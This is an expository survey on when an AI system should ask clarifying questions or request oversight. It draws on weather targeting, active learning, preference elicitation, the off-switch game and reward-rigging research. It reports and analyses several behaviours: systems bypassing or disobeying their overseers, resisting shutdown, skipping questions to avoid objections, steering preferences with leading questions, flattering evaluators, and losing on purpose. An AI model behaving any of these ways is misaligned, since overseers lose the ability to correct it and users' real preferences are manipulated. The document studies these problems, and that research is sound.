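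When there are several forecasts to improve, the two approaches can rank observations differently, because forecasters add up variances and EPIG averages entropies. Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, link the two approaches when each observation changes the covariances only slightly. Their problem is close to the forecaster's, because they choose physical experiments to improve predictions that come partly from a simulation. They also warn that selecting experiments for information about the targets often fails to give the best predictions. Measurements can be especially valuable where the response bends sharply, so they add a score for local curvature.

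David MacKay's 1992 *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derived three criteria, each for a different choice of what to learn about. One of them, as Bickford Smith and colleagues describe it, is the average information gained about predictions at a fixed set of inputs. That fixed set is closer to a verification region than EPIG's targets are. EPIG draws its targets from a distribution, which suits a model that will face cases nobody can list in advance.

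Bickford Smith and colleagues argue against discarding every example that doesn't resemble the targets, because an unusual example can share features with a target, so that the label of one helps predict the label of the other. Similarly, the best place to measure for a Californian forecast may be far out over the Pacific. EPIG can also be used when nobody can label the targets, for instance because they are private. Forecasters are always in this position, since nobody can measure Friday's weather on Wednesday.

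### Questions about preferences

EPIG measures relevance in bits, so it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Active learning can also minimise expected loss directly, but Houlsby and colleagues prefer an information-based objective because the loss may be unknown and expected loss usually takes a lot of computation to calculate. In preference elicitation, the questions are meant to reveal the loss itself. The system is given the decision to make but has to learn how much the person values each result.

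A common model gives every option a utility that is a weighted sum of its features:

$$U(a) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(a)$$

For a flight, the features $\phi_k$ might be price, layovers and departure time, and the unknown weights $w_k$ measure how much each matters to the traveller.

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) study the choice between two prenatal tests for chromosomal abnormalities. The tests differ in accuracy, timing and risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how the patient feels about the possible outcomes. There are more than 70 outcomes, too many to ask about in detail. Chajewska and colleagues therefore start from a probability distribution over the patient's utilities and update it after each answer. They suggest estimating the initial distribution from earlier patients.

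Chajewska and colleagues use *standard gamble* questions. The patient chooses between an outcome $o$ for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $s$ and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the choice shows whether the utility of $o$ is above or below $s$. Conventional interviews vary $s$ for one outcome until the patient is indifferent. Their program instead moves between outcomes, always asking the question with the highest value of information.

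They prove that, for independent utilities, the best $s$ always lies at a point where two courses of action are equally good. Suppose, for example, that a direct flight costs £70 more than one with a layover, and the traveller would pay £20, £60 or £160 to avoid the layover, each with equal probability. The average is £80, so an assistant that doesn't ask books the direct flight, for an expected gain of £10. If it asks whether the traveller would pay £70, it books the direct flight only for someone who would pay £160, and the expected gain rises to £30. If it asks about £40, the gain rises only to about £27. Both questions give 0.92 bits of information, but the first separates the travellers who should fly direct from those who should take the layover.

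The program stops asking when the expected loss from acting now falls below a threshold. This loss is the average gap in value between the recommended action and the best one for the person, so it equals the value of learning the person's preferences completely. In the flight example, the expected loss is £20, and asking the £70 question eliminates it.

Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) points out that good decisions rarely require full knowledge of someone's preferences. A person's feelings about an impossible outcome are irrelevant, and a relevant preference may affect the decision too little to justify a question. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty. Applied to questions, it gives a belief the value

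$$W(b) = \max\Big\{V(b),\ \max_q\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,W(b_y)-c(q)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $V(b)$ is again the expected result of acting now and $c(q)$ is the cost of question $q$. The system either acts now or asks the question that leads to the best future, including any further questions.

A rule that evaluates only the next question can miss the value of asking several. Suppose a hotel-and-car package gains a traveller £10 if they need both and loses £10 otherwise. They need each with an independent probability of one half, so the chance that they need both is 25% and the assistant shouldn't buy the package. A "yes" about either one raises that chance to 50%, where buying only breaks even. Asking about only the hotel or only the car is therefore worth nothing. But asking about one and then, after a "yes", about the other gains £2.50 on average. At £1 per question, this plan costs £1.50 on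 average, so it is worth following. Chajewska and colleagues still consider only the next question, because the full calculation is intractable.

A system can also show someone several options and ask which they like best. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, prove that, under very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one from which the person's favourite has the highest expected utility. Suppose an assistant is helping a traveller choose a flight, and the traveller answers accurately. The assistant can always book the flight the traveller picks, so asking about a set is worth at least as much as recommending it. If some other flight would be better after a particular answer, the assistant could have shown that flight instead. This result makes good questions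 easier to find, because the recommendation problem is simpler and adding one option at a time works well. Viappiani and Boutilier also provide worst-case guarantees for error-prone answers.

All these methods need a prior distribution over preferences. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) instead chooses questions that reduce the largest loss the person could suffer under any utilities consistent with their answers so far. This avoids relying on a doubtful prior, but it gives unlikely preferences as much influence as likely ones.

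Robotics researchers use comparisons to learn a reward function, which scores a robot's behaviour. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues show a person two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and ask which is better. They choose the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights in the reward function. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found that this rule can favour pairs that a person can hardly tell apart. They use information gain instead, in the same form as BALD.

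The answer model explains why this helps. Houlsby and colleagues assume that a person compares options $u$ and $v$ by noisy impressions of their values $f(u)$ and $f(v)$, so that

$$P(u\text{ preferred to }v) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(u)-f(v)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. If the options are almost equally good under every plausible set of weights, the answer is close to a coin toss and BALD's second term cancels its first. The best questions are those that the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily.

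### The three traditions compared

| | Weather targeting | Active learning | Preference elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The state of the atmosphere | The right model, or the labels of future cases | How much a person values each outcome |
| What the system chooses | Where and when to measure | Which example a person labels | Which comparison or gamble a person answers |
| What counts as success | A smaller forecast error in the verification region | More accurate predictions on new cases | A better decision for that person |
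| Model of the answer | A physical quantity plus instrument error | A label that depends on the example, with or without noise | A choice that favours the option with higher utility, with or without error |
| Main cost | Aircraft and flight hours | Labelling time, often treated as equal for every example | The person's time, effort and fatigue |
| Does it look ahead? | Usually one site at a time within a flight | Usually one label at a time | Usually one question at a time, though a POMDP plans sequences |

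*The Cloud Hunter's Problem* (Small, Stefik and colleagues, 2011) places targeted observing within *preposterior analysis*, the study of what data are worth before anyone collects them. Active learning and preference elicitation belong there too, since all three involve imagining possible results, updating on each and averaging the benefit. Preference elicitation comes closest to what an assistant needs, because the value of a question depends on the decision that follows.

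A system can choose all its questions or measurements at the start, or wait for each result before choosing the next. Waiting has no advantage under the forecasters' covariance formula, because the readings don't affect which further site is best. A person's answer, however, often changes which question should come next. Rainforth and colleagues describe adaptive selection as usually more effective than fixing all the measurements at the start.

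The other issue is how to spend a limited budget. Small and colleagues studied an aircraft campaign to sample certain clouds, where the aim was to collect data, not to improve a forecast. Each day the team had to decide whether to fly on the next. Their rule is to fly if the chance of suitable clouds, $p$, satisfies

$$p \ge V(d-1,f) - V(d-1,f-1)$$

Here $V(d,f)$ is the expected number of successful flights with $d$ days and $f$ flights left. The right-hand side is the number of later successes the team would give up by flying now. With two days and one flight left, it is the average chance of suitable clouds, which was 28% in their example. In a retrospective test on a 2009 campaign, the rule yielded 21% more data than the investigators' own decisions.

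The same reasoning could apply to an assistant that may send its supervisor only five oversight requests a day. Sending one now would give up the expected benefit of saving it for later. That benefit would be high in the morning, with many decisions still to come, and would fall to zero by evening if requests remained unused.

### A weather-style procedure for a language model

The comparison suggests how a language model might choose a clarifying question. The procedure below is an inference from the parallel:

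1. Sample many interpretations of the request and discard any that contradict what the user has already said. These are the ensemble, and the earlier conversation plays the part of the routine observations.
2. Work out which action each interpretation implies, and how much harm every other action would do if that interpretation were right. This corresponds to running each ensemble member forward to the verification time.
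3. Write candidate questions and predict how a user who held each interpretation would answer, including the chance of a mistake. This is the counterpart of the instrument and its error variance.
4. For each possible answer, reweight the interpretations by Bayes' rule and find the best action. Average the improvement over the answers.
5. Ask the question with the largest improvement after subtracting its cost, then update and repeat. When no question is worth its cost, act.

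Parts of this procedure already exist. The value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues covers the last three steps, although it has the language model restate its probabilities instead of reweighting a sample. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) presents a system that samples hypotheses and discards contradictory ones, but ranks questions by information gain in bits. The weather parallel mainly adds the second step. Forecasters care about disagreement between ensemble members only if it reaches the verification region. An assistant should likewise ignore disagreement between interpretations that lead to the same action.

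Suppose a user asks a model to "tidy up the shared project folder before the audit", and the model samples ten interpretations. Five involve sorting the files by date and five by client, and one in each group also involves deleting old drafts. Sorting the files the wrong way does 1 unit of harm, keeping drafts that the user wanted gone does 10, and deleting drafts that the user wanted to keep does 50. Each question the model asks counts as 1 unit of harm.

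If the assistant asks nothing, its best action is to choose either order and keep the drafts, with an expected harm of $0.5\times1+0.2\times10=2.5$. A correct answer about the order would provide 1 bit of information but reduce the expected harm by only 0.5, while a correct answer about the drafts would provide 0.72 bits and reduce it by 2. The assistant should therefore ask about the drafts, choose an order itself and start work.

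An assistant sometimes has another option. If it could archive the drafts, causing a harm of 0.5 whatever the user wanted, the question about drafts would be worth only 0.5, and the assistant would do better to archive them without asking.

### Where the parallel is weak

A weather ensemble samples from an enormous number of possible atmospheric states, but they are all combinations of known quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind. Nobody can list the possible meanings of a request in the same way, so sampled interpretations may leave out the intended one. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* warns that all its criteria assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

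Language models make this worse by sampling too narrowly. Rainforth reports a guessing game in which earlier answers had established that a famous person was known for work in the arts and not in science. The model then sampled 200 guesses, which included only six different names, and 93 of them were Vincent van Gogh. Rainforth's remedies include prompting for variety, removing duplicates and checking each hypothesis against every earlier answer.

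Even varied interpretations can all miss what the user meant. Suppose the user with the project folder mainly wanted salary records hidden from the auditors, and none of the ten interpretations includes this. A question about confidential files might reveal it, but the question's calculated value is zero because every sampled interpretation predicts the same answer. An assistant could allow for a meaning it has not thought of, for instance by adding "something else" to its multiple-choice questions. Zhu and Hainy similarly include a term for the discrepancy between their simulation and reality, but they can estimate it from physical measurements. An assistant that sees a request only once has little data for such an estimate.

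People's errors are also harder to model than a dropsonde's. Chajewska and colleagues note that different ways of eliciting utilities produce very different results from the same person, and that the order in which gambles are presented affects the final values. Answers are least reliable when the person is nearly indifferent between the options.

The wording of a question also affects its value. Suppose one in ten users who should answer "no" says "yes" out of politeness or haste. If the assistant asks "Shall I delete the old drafts?", 28% of users will say "yes", made up of the 20% who want this and another 8% who don't. After a "yes", deleting the drafts has an expected harm of about 14 and keeping them about 7, so the assistant should keep them whatever the answer, and the question has no value. If the assistant asks "Shall I keep the old drafts?" instead, every "no" is sincere, and the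 question is worth 1.8. Repeating a badly worded question may not help, because a user who misread it once may misread it again, whereas independent instrument errors shrink when averaged.

Forecasters also have physical laws that connect a measurement over the Pacific with rain in California, but no such law connects an answer about drafts with a user's satisfaction. Forecasters can also check their forecasts against the weather every day. In the procedure above, one language model supplies the interpretations, the predicted answers and the estimates of harm, so a single flaw in that model could distort all three.

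*When, Where, How* (2026) measures part of the connection directly. It uses a model that predicts labels from examples in its input, without retraining. To score a candidate example, the method adds it to the input with each possible label and measures how the predictions for the targets change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change any of those predictions. An assistant could test imagined answers in the same way. However, the score measures only how much the predictions would change, and a large change can make them worse, as with the signal from a flight.

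Measuring the weather leaves it almost unchanged, but asking about a preference can create it. Suppose a traveller with no view on layovers hears "Most people prefer to avoid layovers. Shall I book a direct flight?" and says "yes". An assistant that treats answers as reports of existing preferences will be confident that the traveller wants direct flights. If the question created that preference, the traveller's later choices will match the assistant's belief. The assistant will then be less uncertain and predict better, without having learned anything about what the traveller wanted before it asked.

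## Theory of when to ask an overseer and of influence over the answers

An assistant that asks a clarifying question still makes the decision itself, whereas one that requests oversight can let someone else decide. Suppose an assistant that manages a company's files could delete an old archive. Deleting it is worth +10 if nobody needs it and −20 if somebody does, while leaving it alone is worth 0. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody needs it. It can delete the archive, leave it alone, or let the records manager decide.

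### The value of letting a person decide

Let $U$ be the worth of the action. An assistant acting alone goes ahead only if the average of $U$ is positive, so it expects $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. An overseer who knows $U$ goes ahead exactly when $U$ itself is positive, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. The value of letting the overseer decide is the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

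Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that nobody needs an archive. Deleting it is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −20 if someone does, and keeping it is worth 0. Deleting without asking is then worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$. If the records manager knows whether anyone needs the archive, letting the manager decide is worth $0.7\times10=7$, a gain of 6. If the assistant is instead 99% sure that nobody needs it, deleting without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9, a gain of only 0.2. If each request subtracts 1 from the value of asking, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second.

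This is the value of information for a perfect answer, so it can't be negative. But overseers make mistakes. If the manager is wrong 20% of the time, asking in the first case is worth $0.7\times0.8\times10-0.3\times0.2\times20=4.4$, still well above the 1 from acting alone. In the second case, asking is worth 7.9, which is less than acting alone.

| Chance that deleting is right | Acting alone | Perfect overseer decides | Overseer who errs 20% of the time decides |
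|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

The loss in the last row arises because the manager's decision is binding. If the assistant could treat it as advice, a "no" would lower its confidence only from 99% to 96%, and it would delete the archive anyway. A binding decision can make even a correctly reasoning assistant do worse on average if the assistant is confident enough, whereas advice at worst makes no difference on average. When the assistant is 99% confident, handing over the decision does more harm than good if the manager errs more than about 2% of the time. At 70% confidence, the limit is 46%.

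A single error rate is also a simplification. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people supervising an agent have to judge whether its steps are accurate and safe from a large, varied stream of information while pursuing their own goals. Their error rate therefore depends partly on how the system presents its requests.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

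If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by bypassing them. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because the person's decision carries information about $U$. A robot that regarded the off switch as a random event would not have this reason to wait. For example, if the records manager approved deletions by tossing a coin, waiting in the 70% case would be worth 0.5, less than the 1 from acting alone.

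Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This person lets the action proceed with probability

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta=10$, the manager would approve 73% of the good deletions and 12% of the bad ones, and asking would again be worth about 4.4. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

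$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's worth, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value the robot would lose if overrides came at random, and the first is the value it gains because they don't. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and a completely certain robot will defer only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the robot has to estimate the person's preferences from a message, also finds that the robot defers to a fallible person only if it is uncertain.

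Designers might make a robot safer by making it very uncertain, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, the robot might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

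### When the system is wrongly certain

The calculation uses the system's own probabilities, so it leaves out any possibility the system has ruled out. An assistant that is certain nobody needs the archive will calculate that asking is worth nothing, and if the manager refuses, it will treat the refusal as a mistake.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and may disobey. If its model is correct and the person sometimes errs, it does better than a robot that always obeys. The paper also simulates robots with faulty models of which features of an action the person cares about. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed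 too little, and some would have done better to obey every order.

The proposed remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys a number of orders, ten in the test, and checks whether its model can account for each one taken alone. If the robot fits its estimate of the person's preferences as closely as possible to a single order, that estimate should nearly always lead it to follow the order, unless no preferences in its model could justify it. If the check often fails, the model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the trial period improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the results of the others.

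*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot could pass such a check and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot's prediction matches the order as the robot describes it, so the robot concludes that its model is accurate. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

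Carey's main example is a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants, and a safe action is worth 1. In one system in ten, a wrong sign makes the −50 appear as +54. The faulty system is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both exceed 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. Across all systems, this leads to a loss of 50 five per cent of the time. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the most the person could gain. A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system is free to weigh it against its own estimates.

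If the designers instead build the system so that it must obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty system can find a way around the point where the person could stop it. Rewarding shutdown enough to prevent this makes working systems shut down too. If the designers compensate the system exactly for what it loses by shutting down, any small side benefit of avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make the system avoid it.

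Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove this module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this separation. It considers decision problems in which an agent can be switched off and can tamper with its own reward. No single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted total satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown) in every such problem.

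A system may recognise when it should ask and still not do so. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

### When the overseer knows less than the system

A records manager may know who uses an archive, while only the AI assistant has checked whether a backup exists. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, the assistant's best policy may be to bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

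In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

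In this game, the assistant can ask the user whether to run "the code" but can't say which code it has. If it always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. If it could tell the user which code it has, the user could run only compatible code, for an average of 2.

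Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. But giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing a limited exchange of messages can each make the best policy defer less often. All these results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the person reasons perfectly.

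*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp and detects that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but doesn't ask its operator whether to proceed. The grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so the grasp seems worth $0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$, and the operator would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

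If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would know from the request alone to stop the grasp. This arrangement gains an average of 96 per proposal over never asking, even though the robot gives only a 50% chance that the operator has the priorities in the example. It would fail if the robot also asked about sound shelves, because the operator would then learn nothing from a request. A system should therefore state what it has found when it requests oversight, and its requests become less informative if it sends them about everything.

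*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that together guarantee an agent learning a person's preferences will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The second would be hard to meet in an ordinary office, where a manager may have heard in the corridor about an audit the agent doesn't know of.

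### How many questions to ask, and who loses from guessing

Clarifying questions raise a different problem, because an assistant can often guess one preference from another. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a user with $n$ yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each preference departs from the group's usual one with probability $p$. The assistant knows these proportions but not the user's group. It asks about $k$ preferences, guesses the rest, and earns

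$$n-k-B$$

where $B$ is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, $p$ is 0.1, and the groups are equally large. An assistant that asks nothing gets half its guesses wrong and scores 5. After one question it can guess the user's group fairly well, so its average score rises to 7.4. A second question lowers the score to 6.6, because the assistant loses a point for asking it and the remaining guesses don't become more accurate. If $p$ were close to one half, even the first question would lower the score, since one preference would reveal almost nothing about the others.

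Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one group. Guessing that everyone has the majority's tastes scores 8.2 on average, and no number of questions does better. But the average conceals a large difference between the groups:

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Nearly all the harm from guessing falls on the minority users. Asking two questions would give them much better results, but would take time from the far larger number of people whom the assistant would serve well without asking. An assistant that maximises the average value of information will therefore serve the minority badly, even if its model of the population is accurate.

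Park and colleagues then give extra weight to users with poor results. With a small $p$, the best number of questions first rises as this weight increases, then falls back to zero. At the extreme, only the worst possible result counts. However many questions the assistant asks, every remaining guess may be wrong for some user, but this happens less often when more guesses remain. Asking about everything doesn't help either, because each question takes away one point, leaving every user with nothing.

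The result depends on the size of that penalty. Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's recorded rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking four questions gave the best average score. As they gave more weight to poor results, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, because asking all ten questions left everyone with a positive score. Nobody in this test answered an assistant's questions, and Park and colleagues assume that answers are accurate and equally burdensome for everyone.

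An agent may also be able to search for the missing detail itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that if the agent has no other work left, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

### A question that changes the answer

The calculations so far assume that asking a question doesn't change the person's preferences. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a person prefers option X to option Y. It can ask a neutral question, which doesn't affect the preference and gets a correct answer 90% of the time. Or it can ask a leading question, after which 95% of people want X, whatever they wanted before.

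The assistant begins with 0.97 bits of uncertainty. After the neutral question, 0.46 bits remain on average. The leading question leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about what the person will want afterwards, but the assistant learns nothing from the answer about what they originally wanted.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the later preference | 0.46 bits | 0.29 bits |
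| Uncertainty about the original preference | 0.46 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Chance of satisfying the later preference | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of satisfying the original preference | 90% | 60% |

An assistant whose score depends on the preference a person has after being asked will choose the leading question. Scoring questions by value of information instead of information gain doesn't help, because the leading question also makes people easier to satisfy. The assistant will choose the neutral question if its score depends on the preference the person had before being asked and it has a correct model of how people answer.

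If developers reward the assistant for clarifying questions that are followed by satisfied users, the leading wording will earn more reward and training will favour it, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive. At least 35% of people would end up with a preference that came from the question.

### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. It considers agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it, and defines two properties that the learning process should have.

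A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent's observations serve only as evidence about a fact that the environment has already settled. In symbols,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

where $R$ is a possible reward function, $h$ the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ a possible environment. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not what is true.

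A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible answers. Ordinary Bayesian learning has this property. After the neutral question, the assistant assigns X a probability of 0.93 if the person says X and 0.14 if they say Y. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average to the original 0.6. Learning the later preference is riggable, because the chance that it will be X is 0.6 after one question and 0.95 after the other. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

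Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer comes first. The banker's reward is easier to obtain.

- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't favour one career by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so the process is influenceable.
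- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick a career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

They tested these cases with a simple learning agent on a small grid. A banker got a reward of 10 for reaching some money, a doctor got a reward of 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a second agent to pursue whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her.

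| What the parents will say | What the first agent learned to do | Score by its own measure | Score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

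In the first row, the agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it already knows, because the banker's reward counts only after the agent hears the answer. In the second, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it doesn't ask. This matters for oversight because an assistant that can count an action as possibly acceptable until someone objects has a reason not to ask.

Unriggable processes can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent will be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it will be rewarded for losing. The two rewards remain equally likely, so the swap isn't rigging, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

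### Preferences that change

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy requires a correct answer that exists independently of the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for when people's preferences change and the system can influence those changes. Their model adds the person's state of mind, $\theta$, to the usual description of a decision problem. Each action may change both the world and $\theta$, and a person may judge the same events differently under different values of $\theta$.

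In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first, so showing him one gives a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that gives +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Bob's earlier self would want the system never to show him the theories, and his later self would want it always to, so no policy is best by both standards. The mathematics doesn't determine which self should count. The same numbers could also describe a situation in which the influence might seem welcome.

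Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the influence |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or lead people into lives they come to dislike |
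| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | One step can be enough to influence someone, and the system is less capable |
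| One state of mind chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| Every possible state of mind, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third objective, which favoured the neutral question, has a weakness illustrated by an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. The system goes on encouraging him because only his original self's judgement counts.

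According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training language models on people's comparisons of finished responses resembles the second objective. A response can win a comparison by flattering or persuading the person judging it, and researchers have documented such flattery in language models.

### What the remedies assume

One proposed defence is to make the system short-sighted. A system that looked only one or two steps ahead would not convert Bob, because the benefit comes later. But the leading question brings its benefit within a single exchange, so an assistant that considers only the next answer would still choose it. A short horizon can even make matters worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait pleases a reader now and destroys their trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

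Judging questions by the original preference works in the calculation above, but it depends on the answer model. Suppose the assistant mistakes the leading question for a neutral one that people answer correctly 95% of the time. It would expect only 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the original preference to remain, so it would choose the leading question. The assistant might notice the mistake in its records, because accurate reports would produce the answer X about 59% of the time, not 95%. But it could also conclude that nearly everybody had preferred X all along. To distinguish these explanations, developers could randomly assign the two wordings to similar groups of people. This would measure the influence on the group, but wouldn't identify which individuals had changed their minds.

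More answers don't correct a biased answer model. In the theoretical working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers comparisons in which only a fraction of cases matter for choosing the right policy, and answers in those cases lean only slightly one way. Suppose these are 5% of cases and the lean is 60 to 40. By Gaikwad's formula, reducing the expected loss to a tenth of its maximum takes about 115 answers from such cases, which means looking through about 2,300 cases to find them. This assumes that something reliably flags these cases and that the direction of the lean is known. If people tend to favour the worse option in these cases, collecting more answers makes a majority vote more likely to pick it.

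Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual target, which the second agent in their experiment uses. Suppose someone tells a system to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour. The system can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For the leading question, the target would be the answer the person would have given to the neutral one. The method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must specify the alternative course of events, and the system must predict it accurately without ever observing it. The method also excludes good influence. For example, a traveller may have good reason to change their mind after learning from a question that the cheaper flight lands after the last train.

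Forbidding influence altogether has the same drawback, and it also requires predicting how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. The last of the eight objectives permits only influence that the person would accept in every state of mind they could come to have. But if a traveller could come to want either of two flights, and the wrong flight is worse than none, booking either one fails this test. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that rarely act or judge which influence is acceptable.

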